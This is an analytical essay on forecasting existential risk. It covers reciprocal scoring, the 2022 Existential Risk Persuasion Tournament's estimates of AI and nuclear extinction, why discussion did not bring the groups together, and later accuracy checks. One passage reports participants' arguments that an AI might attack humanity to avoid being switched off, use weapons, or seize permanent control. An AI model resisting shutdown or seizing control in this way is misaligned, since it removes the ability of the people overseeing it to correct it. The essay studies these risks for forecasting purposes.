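The other experiment did use two teams, each of a dozen skilled forecasters. Over two weeks in the summer of 2020, they forecast American deaths from Covid-19 in 2020 and 2021. They also forecast how many people would die if the government adopted each of eleven policies, and each of two combinations of those policies. For the first four days, the forecasters worked without seeing anyone else's answers.

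Karger and colleagues told forecasters to assume that each policy, such as a mask mandate, started immediately and that nothing else changed. Without this instruction, a forecaster who thought masks saved lives could still have predicted more deaths with a mandate, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying.

The two teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. They expected the largest benefit, more than 40,000 lives saved that year, from combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order. They expected almost no benefit from a $20 billion vaccine prize. Later studies supported the low rankings for contact tracing and for banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But several found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had considered the most effective single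 policy. The researchers point out that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

The forecasts of total deaths can be checked directly, and they were too low.

| Year | Median forecast | Forecast with a 5% chance of being exceeded | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 280,000 | 450,000 | Just under 379,000 |
| 2021 | 110,000 | 300,000 | Just under 317,000 by 29 September |

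An ordinary Brier-scored panel might have made the same mistake, since few people in August 2020 expected 2021 to be so deadly. But forecasters rewarded for matching the other team had no reason to stand out by warning of it.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 respondents said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. Seven of the 19 said they had sometimes used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate.

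### When both teams are wrong

Reciprocal scoring works worst when everybody shares the same error. Suppose a forecaster is convinced that the chance of a disaster is 4% but expects the other team to say 1%, because most superforecasters dismiss a danger she has studied closely. If she puts three quarters of the weight on the prize and a quarter on the truth, the formula above gives 1.75% as her best forecast. The method would reward her for hiding most of her disagreement and penalise her for reporting 4%, even if she was right.

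Specialists and superforecasters disagree widely about nuclear war and AI, so such cases could be common. Scoring forecasts against a team of only superforecasters would reward agreement with them, though their track records come from other kinds of questions.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between teams may reflect "shared misconceptions". They call reciprocal scoring a "silver-standard" measure, below the gold standard of checking forecasts against outcomes. They think it deserves trust only if it reduces random variation or bias in forecasts, or helps predict observable events. They propose asking each long-range question twice, once about the event and once about the other team's answer, and testing how well the answers predict developments over the next few years.

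The researchers expect reciprocal scoring's advantage over ordinary scoring to grow with the time horizon. In Tetlock's earlier research, accuracy fell fastest when experts devoted to one big theory made five-year forecasts in their own field. He suspected that distant deadlines had made them less careful. Reciprocal scoring gives feedback within days, which might restore some of that care. The researchers guessed that forecasts keep a fraction *d*^√*t* of their initial accuracy after *t* years, with *d* at 0.75 for ordinary scoring and 0.9 for reciprocal scoring. After 25 years, forecasts would keep 24% under ordinary scoring and 59% under reciprocal scoring.

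Nobody had measured either figure. Quick feedback could also have the opposite effect, because forecasters learn from it how well they know their colleagues but nothing about pandemics, and they might learn to share their colleagues' blind spots.

The proposed validation would detect some shared errors. If both teams thought laboratory accidents were rare and several happened within three years, organisers would notice. But both teams could judge accidents correctly and still misjudge how many people an engineered virus could kill, and the validation would not detect that error. For extinction, reciprocal scoring can therefore reward effort and expose careless guesses, but it can't show that a well-researched consensus is right.

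Some of the other contests in the 2022 proposal stay closer to outcomes. In one, teams write explanations for their forecasts and try to improve the forecasts of their rivals. If a reader changes her probability from *p* to *p*′ after reading an explanation, its value is

(*p* − *x*)² − (*p*′ − *x*)²

where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An explanation that moves her from 30% to 60% before an event that happens earns 0.49 − 0.16, or 0.33. If the event doesn't happen, the explanation loses 0.27. Teams therefore gain nothing from being persuasive and wrong.

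Another contest asks each team to predict how much the other team thinks a policy would reduce a risk. Nobody can check the estimates of the policy's effect, since they concern a world in which the policy started at once. To illustrate what all their methods might achieve together, Karger and colleagues imagined a biological threat with a 10% chance of wiping out humanity by 2100. In their example, ordinary expert advice leads to a policy that lowers the risk to 8%, while advice from their tournaments leads to one that lowers it to 5.7%. They admit the numbers are guesses, so the example shows only how large the benefit would be if every part of the plan worked.

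### Early warnings

The 2022 proposal also asks forecasters to look for early-warning indicators, events within a few years that would change the odds of a later disaster. Good indicators would each be closely related to the disaster but not to each other, so that each one adds information. The researchers would arrange some of them in conditional trees, diagrams that give the chance of a disaster after each combination of earlier events.

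A useful indicator must be informative and reasonably likely. Karger and colleagues contrast a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo, which would greatly raise the risk of extinction but is very unlikely, with small naval clashes in the South China Sea, which are much more likely but would barely change the risk.

Suppose the attack has a 1-in-100,000 chance and would raise a forecaster's estimate of extinction from 1% to 30%. Also suppose a clash has a 5% chance and would raise the estimate from 1% to 1.2%. Multiplying each chance by the size of the change gives 0.0003 percentage points for the attack and 0.01 for the clash. By this measure, asking about the clash is more than thirty times as useful, although the clash sounds far less important.

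These indicators improve on Armstrong's near misses by including political and technical changes as well as narrow escapes. But experts still have to judge how likely each event is to lead to a disaster, which is also the main weakness of near misses. Because forecasts are less accurate over longer periods, the researchers advise people who care about the distant future to rely mainly on short-range ones. They see survival as a series of challenges lasting five to ten years each.

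### Judging chances below 1%

Many of the relevant probabilities are below 1%, where people's judgements are unreliable. People tend to exaggerate a tiny chance when a question draws attention to it and to ignore it otherwise. Karger and colleagues suggest three changes to how organisers collect and score such forecasts. Organisers can fix the probability and ask for the outcome, for example by asking what death toll has only a 0.1% chance of being exceeded. They can use diagrams that break an unlikely event into more familiar steps. They can also replace the Brier score with the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

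The prize for matching the other team would need a similar change. If the penalty is the squared gap between probabilities, a forecaster who says 0.1% when the other team's median is 1% is penalized only 0.000081, so she has almost no reason to find out which is right. A prize based on ratios would penalize that tenfold gap as much as one between 1% and 10%. Forecasters were not asked for probabilities this small in either of the 2021 experiments.

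The proposed training would have forecasters practise in simulated worlds, which might include one climate model that returns to normal after a shock and another in which small changes feed on themselves. Forecasters would also check their answers for contradictions, such as giving war in the next three years a lower probability than war in any one of those years. The researchers warn that, over a century of research, such training has proved hard to carry over to new subjects. They expected the work to be more ambitious than an earlier American government programme on forecasting what might have been, which cost tens of millions of dollars.

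Some scholars want scoring rules that punish underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, since overlooking a real danger could be fatal. Karger and colleagues oppose this, arguing that rewarding exaggeration would make the forecasts less credible and that officials can allow for the consequences of being wrong when they decide what to do. They are right to separate forecasting from decision-making. An official who receives a forecast of 5% can't plan sensibly without knowing whether the forecaster believes 5% or believes 1% and deliberately inflated it.

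### Questions too dangerous to ask

A tournament on biological weapons might help someone build such a weapon by producing an information hazard, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread. Karger and colleagues say it would be reckless to hold a contest about which pathogens an attacker could most effectively modify. Intelligence agencies might run one in secret, but only if the benefits for defence outweighed the danger of leaks.

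Researchers disagree about how tightly to restrict research that could be misused. Some want few restrictions because they expect defensive technology to stay ahead of attackers. Others would block any study that a credible expert can link to a plausible misuse. Under the 2022 proposal, each camp would predict how the other thinks an elite panel of scientists would judge the danger. If one camp gives a 1-in-1,000 chance that attackers gain the advantage and the other gives 999 in 1,000, the exercise would at least show how much of their dispute is about facts and how much is about values.

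The researchers' working rule is to proceed unless leading scientists raise an alarm, and then to slow down. They thought this was already happening with engineered pandemics. The rule makes sense, but it conflicts with the rest of the plan. The contests reward forecasters for finding the most informative questions, and in biology those may also be the most useful to an attacker. If organisers keep the answers secret, outside researchers can't check them for the shared errors that reciprocal scoring is likely to miss.

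## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In June 2022, three months after Karger and colleagues published their proposal, the Forecasting Research Institute began using reciprocal scoring in a tournament on human extinction. The institute paid specialists and superforecasters to forecast the same disasters and argue about them until the end of October. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction, so that the two groups would converge on good estimates. The groups' forecasts were almost as far apart at the end of the tournament as at the start.

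Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, planned the tournament with Tetlock in 2021. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he recalled looking for a systematic survey of these risks and finding estimates by individuals such as Ord, a few policy reports, and a poll in which conference attendees had quickly written down numbers. Because earlier estimates often covered different events, the organisers spent about six months writing detailed definitions.

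The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world population to below 5,000. Despite the tournament's name, these definitions leave out some existential catastrophes, such as an AI taking permanent control of the world without killing anyone.

### Participants, stages and prizes

Published accounts disagree about how many superforecasters and experts took part. Hadshar's overview of the AI results, written with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, whereas Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Morris's figures must be right, because a table in Hadshar's overview shows that 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI.

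The experts included about 30 specialists in AI, 14 in nuclear weapons and 15 in existential risk generally. Two analysts classified applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The organisers advertised on the online forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members often worry about extinction, and approached many superforecasters personally. They asked participants for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

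The tournament had four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from all fields. They discussed their forecasts and revised them.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other and revised again.
4. Each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

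Every participant had to forecast the main disasters for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received 45 randomly selected shorter-range questions, on subjects such as spending on AI. Participants wrote more than five million words to explain their answers.

On questions about dates after 2030, participants earned more by correctly predicting what other experts and superforecasters would say. Teammates also voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. These prizes rewarded good explanation more directly than persuasion, because a comment can be useful without changing anyone's mind.

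### The estimates for 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reported the headline medians in July 2023. Its all-cause figures come from experts in every field, while its figures for each single cause come only from specialists in that cause.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Which experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | All fields |
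| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | AI specialists |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | All fields |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | AI specialists |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | Nuclear specialists |

These figures are easy to mix up. Even Karger once gave 6% and 1% in his interview as the estimates for extinction from AI, but those are the estimates for extinction from any cause.

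The specialists and superforecasters disagreed far more in percentage points about extinction from AI than about extinction from nuclear weapons. But the ratios were similar, with the specialists' median about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and seven times for nuclear weapons. Karger said either measure can be the right one. A funder who multiplies the risk by the harm needs the ratio, while an official who wants to keep a risk below 5% cares about percentage points.

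The groups agreed on natural dangers such as asteroid impacts and solar flares, with median estimates of about 0.004% for extinction. Karger inferred from this that the experts were not simply more pessimistic about everything. Both groups could start from scientists' long record of asteroid impacts.

The superforecasters' medians for individual causes show how differently they judged the chance that a disaster would kill almost everyone:

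| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Non-human causes such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The medians in the extinction column add up to less than 0.5%, while the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was 1%. These figures can differ because the organisers asked for the total separately, and medians need not add up.

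The figures for pathogens deserve less weight than the others. The tournament's funders feared that debating engineered diseases would spread dangerous information, so the organisers asked about pathogens only in a survey afterwards, and no team discussed the answers. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, whereas Ord thought an engineered pandemic about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe.

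Individual forecasts differed far more than the group medians did. Some superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero. Among the rest, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. The superforecasters and AI specialists were also further apart on earlier dates. For extinction from AI by 2030, the superforecasters' median was one in a million and the AI specialists' was one in 5,000.

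The gap had surprisingly little effect on how the two groups wanted to allocate resources. Both gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers. In the final survey, however, superforecasters gave slightly more weight to nuclear weapons than to AI when asked how to spend $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet working on any of these risks.

### What they argued about

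The two groups agreed more closely on how AI would develop than on its effects on people. Experts expected an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and superforecasters expected it by 2060. Experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. But AI specialists gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a year before 2100, compared with 2–3% from superforecasters. Karger suggested that superforecasters expected society to absorb new abilities gradually and under regulation.

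Sceptics in the tournament argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to spend resources hunting them down. They also expected people to defend themselves and to keep AI away from critical systems. The worried side answered that an AI could use biological weapons, nuclear weapons or attacks on supply chains, and would need to succeed only once. They thought it might attack to avoid being switched off, or consume resources that people need to live. They also expected companies to give AI control of important systems because it would run them more efficiently.

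The point about remote places is a reason to doubt extinction, but gives little reason to doubt a catastrophe that most of humanity survives. This may be why AI specialists' estimates were nearly eight times those of superforecasters for extinction but less than six times for catastrophe.

If the dispute were mainly about when powerful AI would arrive, assuming the same date should have narrowed the gap. The final survey asked people to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, up from 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption. The AI specialists' median rose from 2% to 6%. Hadshar describes the superforecasters' change as a more than fourfold increase, but different wording could account for all of the increase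 in both groups. The new question asked about human extinction without stating that AI had to cause it, and the medians for extinction from any cause were already 1% among superforecasters and 6% among all experts.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The organisers had expected the debate to bring the groups closer to agreement. According to Morris, the groups disagreed nearly as much at the end on the questions that had divided them most, such as extinction from AI.

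This is odd because closing the gap did not require very strong evidence. To move from 0.38% to 3%, a superforecaster needs evidence that is about eight times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it will not. One very good argument might be enough. Just learning that thirty well-informed people believed 3% should have raised her estimate somewhat, if she thought they were honest and competent. The specialists had equally good reason to lower their estimates.

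More time would probably not have brought participants much closer to agreement. Even the most active rarely changed their minds, and people in a later project on AI risk spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and still converged very little. Lack of effort is the simplest explanation for the disagreement, and some evidence supports it. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. He often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning, and he found other people's notes hasty and hard to follow.

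The format may have been a bigger obstacle. Participants argued in written comment threads, and one described his teammates as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another wanted to arrange calls because he could not remember ever changing his mind in a comment thread. A third wondered whether working first with their own group had made people loyal to it. Nobody tested these ideas, since every team used the same format.

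Participants may also have begun with different assumptions about how fragile the world is. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risks. If a general outlook produced all three estimates, an argument about AI would do little to change that outlook. One commenter described the dispute over AI as a choice between an inside view, based on the details of the case, and an outside view, based on how often similar things have happened. The agreement on asteroids fits this explanation, because a long record of impacts leaves less room for a person's general outlook to affect the estimate.

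Selection could also have produced the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and specialists who think extinction is a silly subject probably wouldn't spend months forecasting it. Karger noted that selection could also have narrowed the gap. The most worried specialists may have been too busy working on the dangers to take part, and three superforecasters refused because they thought the risks were not serious and the experts were wrong. He was not very concerned about bias among the experts because their estimates resembled those in earlier studies. This resemblance is weak evidence against bias, because earlier studies such as the 2008 Oxford survey also relied on people who had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes. Selection can explain why the groups started far apart, but not why discussion failed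 to bring them closer, unless it also favoured people with firm opinions.

There is some evidence that superforecasters understood the experts' views and discounted them. They predicted the experts' forecasts about as well as the experts themselves did. The three superforecasters who refused to take part openly distrusted the experts. Those who took part did not necessarily share that distrust, since they may have respected the experts and still found their arguments weak.

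The 2025 paper favors a psychological explanation. It suggests that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions because they would not soon be embarrassed by being proved wrong. As evidence, it reports that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. These people also overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

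The first finding is ambiguous because someone who sincerely believes that AI will become dangerous only after 2030 would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The second is better evidence of biased thinking because the organisers could check people's beliefs about each other against the actual forecasts. Even so, sceptics had just as little risk of embarrassment, since nobody can prove them wrong about 2100 for decades either.

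Short-range questions gave participants little to learn from while they argued. Participants who were worried about existential risk and those who weren't mostly gave similar answers, so Morris concluded that at least some of the questions had failed as early warnings. The results so far also don't show which side to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no correlation between accuracy on the short-range questions and beliefs about long-term risk.

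### Better predictions of other people, lower estimates of risk

Participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. For each group, the table shows the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 alongside the median for the fifth of the group who best predicted others' forecasts.

| Group | Everyone | Best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
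| Superforecasters | 0.38% (88 people) | 0.088% (16 people) |
| AI specialists | 3% (29 people) | 0.24% (5 people) |

A hopeful interpretation is that people who understand others' reasoning also understand the risks, so the lower risk estimates deserve more weight. Hadshar cites evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also tend to do well on short-term questions, but nobody knows whether this holds for questions about 2100.

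Another, less flattering explanation is that superforecasters may know each other's habits. They had better scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small community, and many of them have spent years discussing forecasts together. An AI specialist with no such contacts would score worse even if she were right about AI.

People may also assume that others think as they do, which would help anyone whose opinion was typical but can't explain the whole pattern. It would favour superforecasters with estimates near their group's median of 0.38%, or between that and the experts' 3%, but the best predictors had a median of 0.088%. The figure for AI specialists is based on five people, so replacing one or two could change it a lot.

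### Criticisms of the sample and the questions

The groups of 14 nuclear specialists and 30 AI specialists were small, especially since individual answers differed by factors of thousands. Karger defended the nuclear group as a baseline for later work. The institute's 2024 nuclear survey, with 110 experts, partly addressed this criticism.

The report gave confidence intervals for the medians, and some readers thought they looked too narrow for such uncertain events. For total extinction risk, the upper bound was only two to five times the lower bound. One commenter explained that the intervals show how precisely the sample measures a group's median opinion, not how unsure each forecaster was or how far the whole group might be from the truth.

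Critics worried more about recruitment. Grilo, who had bet against Colbourn on extinction, asked for experts from more varied backgrounds. Another reader suggested that joining a forecasting tournament was a much stranger commitment for a specialist than for a superforecaster, so the specialists who accepted might be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including extinction by AI. This reader proposed giving participants personality tests and recruiting a comparison group of academics in unrelated fields. The report had warned that its experts might not represent their fields, but he expected most people to forget the warning when they quoted the numbers.

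Grilo also objected to the gap between the two definitions. A catastrophe requires the death of 10% of humanity, while extinction requires the population to fall by about 99.99994%. He suspected that many forecasters had instead imagined a disaster that killed 99% or 99.99%, leaving between 800,000 and 80 million people alive. He asked for questions at several levels in between.

Karger also acknowledged that the organisers had spread participants over too many subjects. Too few people answered the same short-range question both early and late in the tournament, so the organisers could not tell whether the debate had brought opinions closer on those questions.

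### Percentages and odds

The researchers found their largest effect in the study of college graduates that Grace and colleagues cited, when they changed how they asked for an answer. The researchers surveyed 912 graduates as a comparison group and asked for percentages, as in the tournament. The median estimates were a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction from AI.

In a follow-up survey, the researchers gave people from the same sample ten example probabilities, including the 1-in-2 chance that a fair coin lands on tails, the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and the 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States. They then asked people to fill in the missing number in "1 in X".

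| Outcome by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X" with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The two versions should have produced the same answers, but their answers differed by far more than the eightfold gap that remained between AI specialists and superforecasters after four months of debate.

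Readers of the announcement disagreed about the cause. One thought percentages make people think of numbers between 1 and 99, because they usually see them for things like elections, while odds remind them of lotteries. Another thought the examples mattered more, since anyone who has just read about lightning and presidents may assume they should give a very small number. The survey changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its results can't separate the two effects. The second reader proposed a better test, in which some people would see examples of rare events with percentages and others would see examples of common events, such as the roll of a die, with odds.

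Neither set of answers is easy to believe. If the percentages are too high, it does not follow that the odds are right. One in 15 million for extinction from every cause is about 650 times lower than the superforecasters' estimate for natural causes such as asteroids alone. (They gave that estimate as a percentage, so it may be inflated too.)

An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, expected a much smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most experts had already thought about their estimates and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Both points are reasonable, but the critic replied that even a much smaller effect could be enormous. If the odds format lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of a thousand, their median for extinction from AI would fall from 1 in 260 to 1 in 260,000. The organisers had not tried both formats on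 the participants.

Karger had told Rodriguez that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the true risks could be higher or lower than the medians. Morris describes a kind of observer effect, in which people exaggerate a tiny chance once somebody asks about it. Supporters of strong precautions argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, officials should treat the smaller number as if it were the larger one. One reader answered that people probably err mostly upward, because someone who believes 0.000001% may well say 0.001%, while few people do the reverse. If he is right, this rule would make officials too cautious.

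The institute planned to ask for comparisons instead of numbers, such as whether extinction is more or less likely than death by lightning, and to check whether each person's answers were consistent. Those checks can expose careless answers, but consistent answers can still be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The institute also planned to test forecasters in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities, which could show directly whether people are more accurate when they answer in percentages or in odds.

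## How the tournament's forecasts have fared, and what a score can show about small probabilities

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The total presumably counts each date as a separate question. The 38 covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which graded the forecasts and looked for a link between accuracy and beliefs about extinction.

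The institute reported accuracy in standard deviations because it makes no sense to average a $3 error in the price of hydrogen with a 10-point error in an AI test score. Standard deviations show how large a gap is compared with the usual variation between forecasters. On a bell curve, a forecaster one standard deviation above the median is more accurate than 84% of the others.

| Comparison | Gap in accuracy, in standard deviations |
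|---|---|
| Most accurate group in the tournament over the least accurate | 0.18 |
| Median of all participants' forecasts over individual participants | About 1 |
| Median participant over the educated public | 1.82 |

Superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields. The largest gap between groups, 0.18, is about the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles and was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both clearly beat the public, whose scores would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile among participants.

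Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did better. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Both rules benefited from the choice of questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

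### What they got wrong

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
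| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The last column shows how strongly each result favours the experts. The four results were not independent, since the same advances in language models raised all the scores. Multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65 to 1, therefore overstates the evidence. If the results amount to a single piece of evidence, it favours the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

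By contrast, forecasters overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million.

In all six cases the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made the experts more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Specialists may simply be enthusiastic about their own fields, so their greater accuracy about AI is weaker evidence of special insight than it appears.

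The next large group of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030, but similar people have forecast newer questions. Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the institute's expert panel, reviewed 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

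AI again progressed faster in mathematics than nearly everyone expected. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected less. It had reached 94% by September. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers forecast when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median date was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one such problem. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

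The evidence is less one-sided for 2025 alone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. It was 20 percentage points too low on the fifth, a cybersecurity test called Cybench, partly because some respondents had not extended the existing trend. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This matters for the dispute about extinction, because many superforecasters had expected AI to advance faster than it changed society.

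### Does accuracy predict beliefs about extinction?

The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by their short-range accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With 169 people, a correlation would have to be about 0.15 to be significant, so the data can't rule out a weak link. But the scores don't help a funder decide whether to believe the AI specialists' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI.

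Waiting for the outcome would hardly help either. To see why, treat the two medians as rival hypotheses about the true chance. An observation changes the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities that each gives to it:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation at 0.38%) / (probability of the observation at 3%)

If humanity survives AI until 2100, that outcome will have been 0.9962/0.97, or 1.027, times as likely under the superforecasters' figure as under the specialists'. The odds would therefore move towards the superforecasters by less than 3%. A historian in 2100 who initially thought the two figures equally likely to be right would then give the lower one a 50.7% chance. Extinction would favour the specialists by 0.03/0.0038, or 7.9 to 1, but nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

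To reach stronger evidence, one would need many independent questions of the same kind, each about a disaster to which one side gave 3% and the other 0.38%. The ratios from separate questions multiply, so their logarithms add. If 3% is the true chance, the average contribution of each question in favour of 3% is

0.03 × ln(0.03/0.0038) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.9962) = 0.036

If 0.38% is the true chance, the average contribution in favour of 0.38% is

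0.9962 × ln(0.9962/0.97) + 0.0038 × ln(0.0038/0.03) = 0.019

Evidence of 20 to 1 requires a total of ln 20, or about 3. Dividing this by the unrounded averages gives 83 questions if 3% is right and 160 if 0.38% is right. The first number is smaller because a single disaster outweighs about 78 questions on which nothing happens.

These are averages, and the actual outcomes could easily be misleading by chance. Even if 3% is right, there is an 8% chance that none of the 83 disasters happens, in which case the evidence would favour the wrong figure by 9 to 1.

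The Brier score barely separates the two sides. After one question on which nothing happens, the 3% forecaster has a score of 0.0009 and the 0.38% forecaster has 0.00001. The gap is about a ninth of what separates forecasts of 60% and 61% for an event that happens. Over many questions, the expected scores are:

| True chance | Forecaster who says 3% | Forecaster who says 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.0291 | 0.0298 |
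| 0.38% | 0.0045 | 0.0038 |

When one forecaster says 3% and another says 0.38%, whichever is right leads by an average of (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007, per question. If the true chance is 3%, it takes about 680 questions for that lead to reach twice its standard error. That is twice as many questions as it takes to separate forecasts of 60% and 70% when 70% is right.

Questions on which the two groups disagree more sharply can be far more informative. One that resolves in 2030 is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by about 1.09 to 1. Either result would be stronger evidence than the same answer to the extinction question, and it would arrive 70 years sooner. But it would only be evidence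 about when powerful AI arrives, and people who agree on that can still disagree about whether it will kill anyone.

### Should governments ignore the numbers?

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on such forecasts. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept. They do not object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise.

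They see only three ways for a forecaster to justify a probability to a sceptic. She can count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. She can calculate it from a reliable theory, but nobody has one for technological progress or for how people would govern it. Otherwise she can only offer her own judgement. They make an exception for asteroids, because analysts have both a long record of impacts and reliable physics.

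Narayanan and Kapoor thought the tournament was the best exercise of its kind. They used it to argue that anyone discussing superintelligent machines is speculating, and that experience in forecasting elections doesn't make the guesses better. The middle half of the AI specialists' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. The forecasters' written reasons contained few quantitative models. Some speculated, for example, that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and wipe out humanity by accident.

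They also argued that a track record can't show that someone exaggerates small risks. They imagined two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%. They calculated that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.

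The example makes the problem look harder than it is, because the two forecasters answer different questions and luck on ordinary questions outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, most of that luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either scoring rule. An auditor could also ignore the scores and look only at the events to which the second forecaster gave 1%. If those forecasts were accurate, about ten in a thousand of the events would happen, but in the example only about five would.

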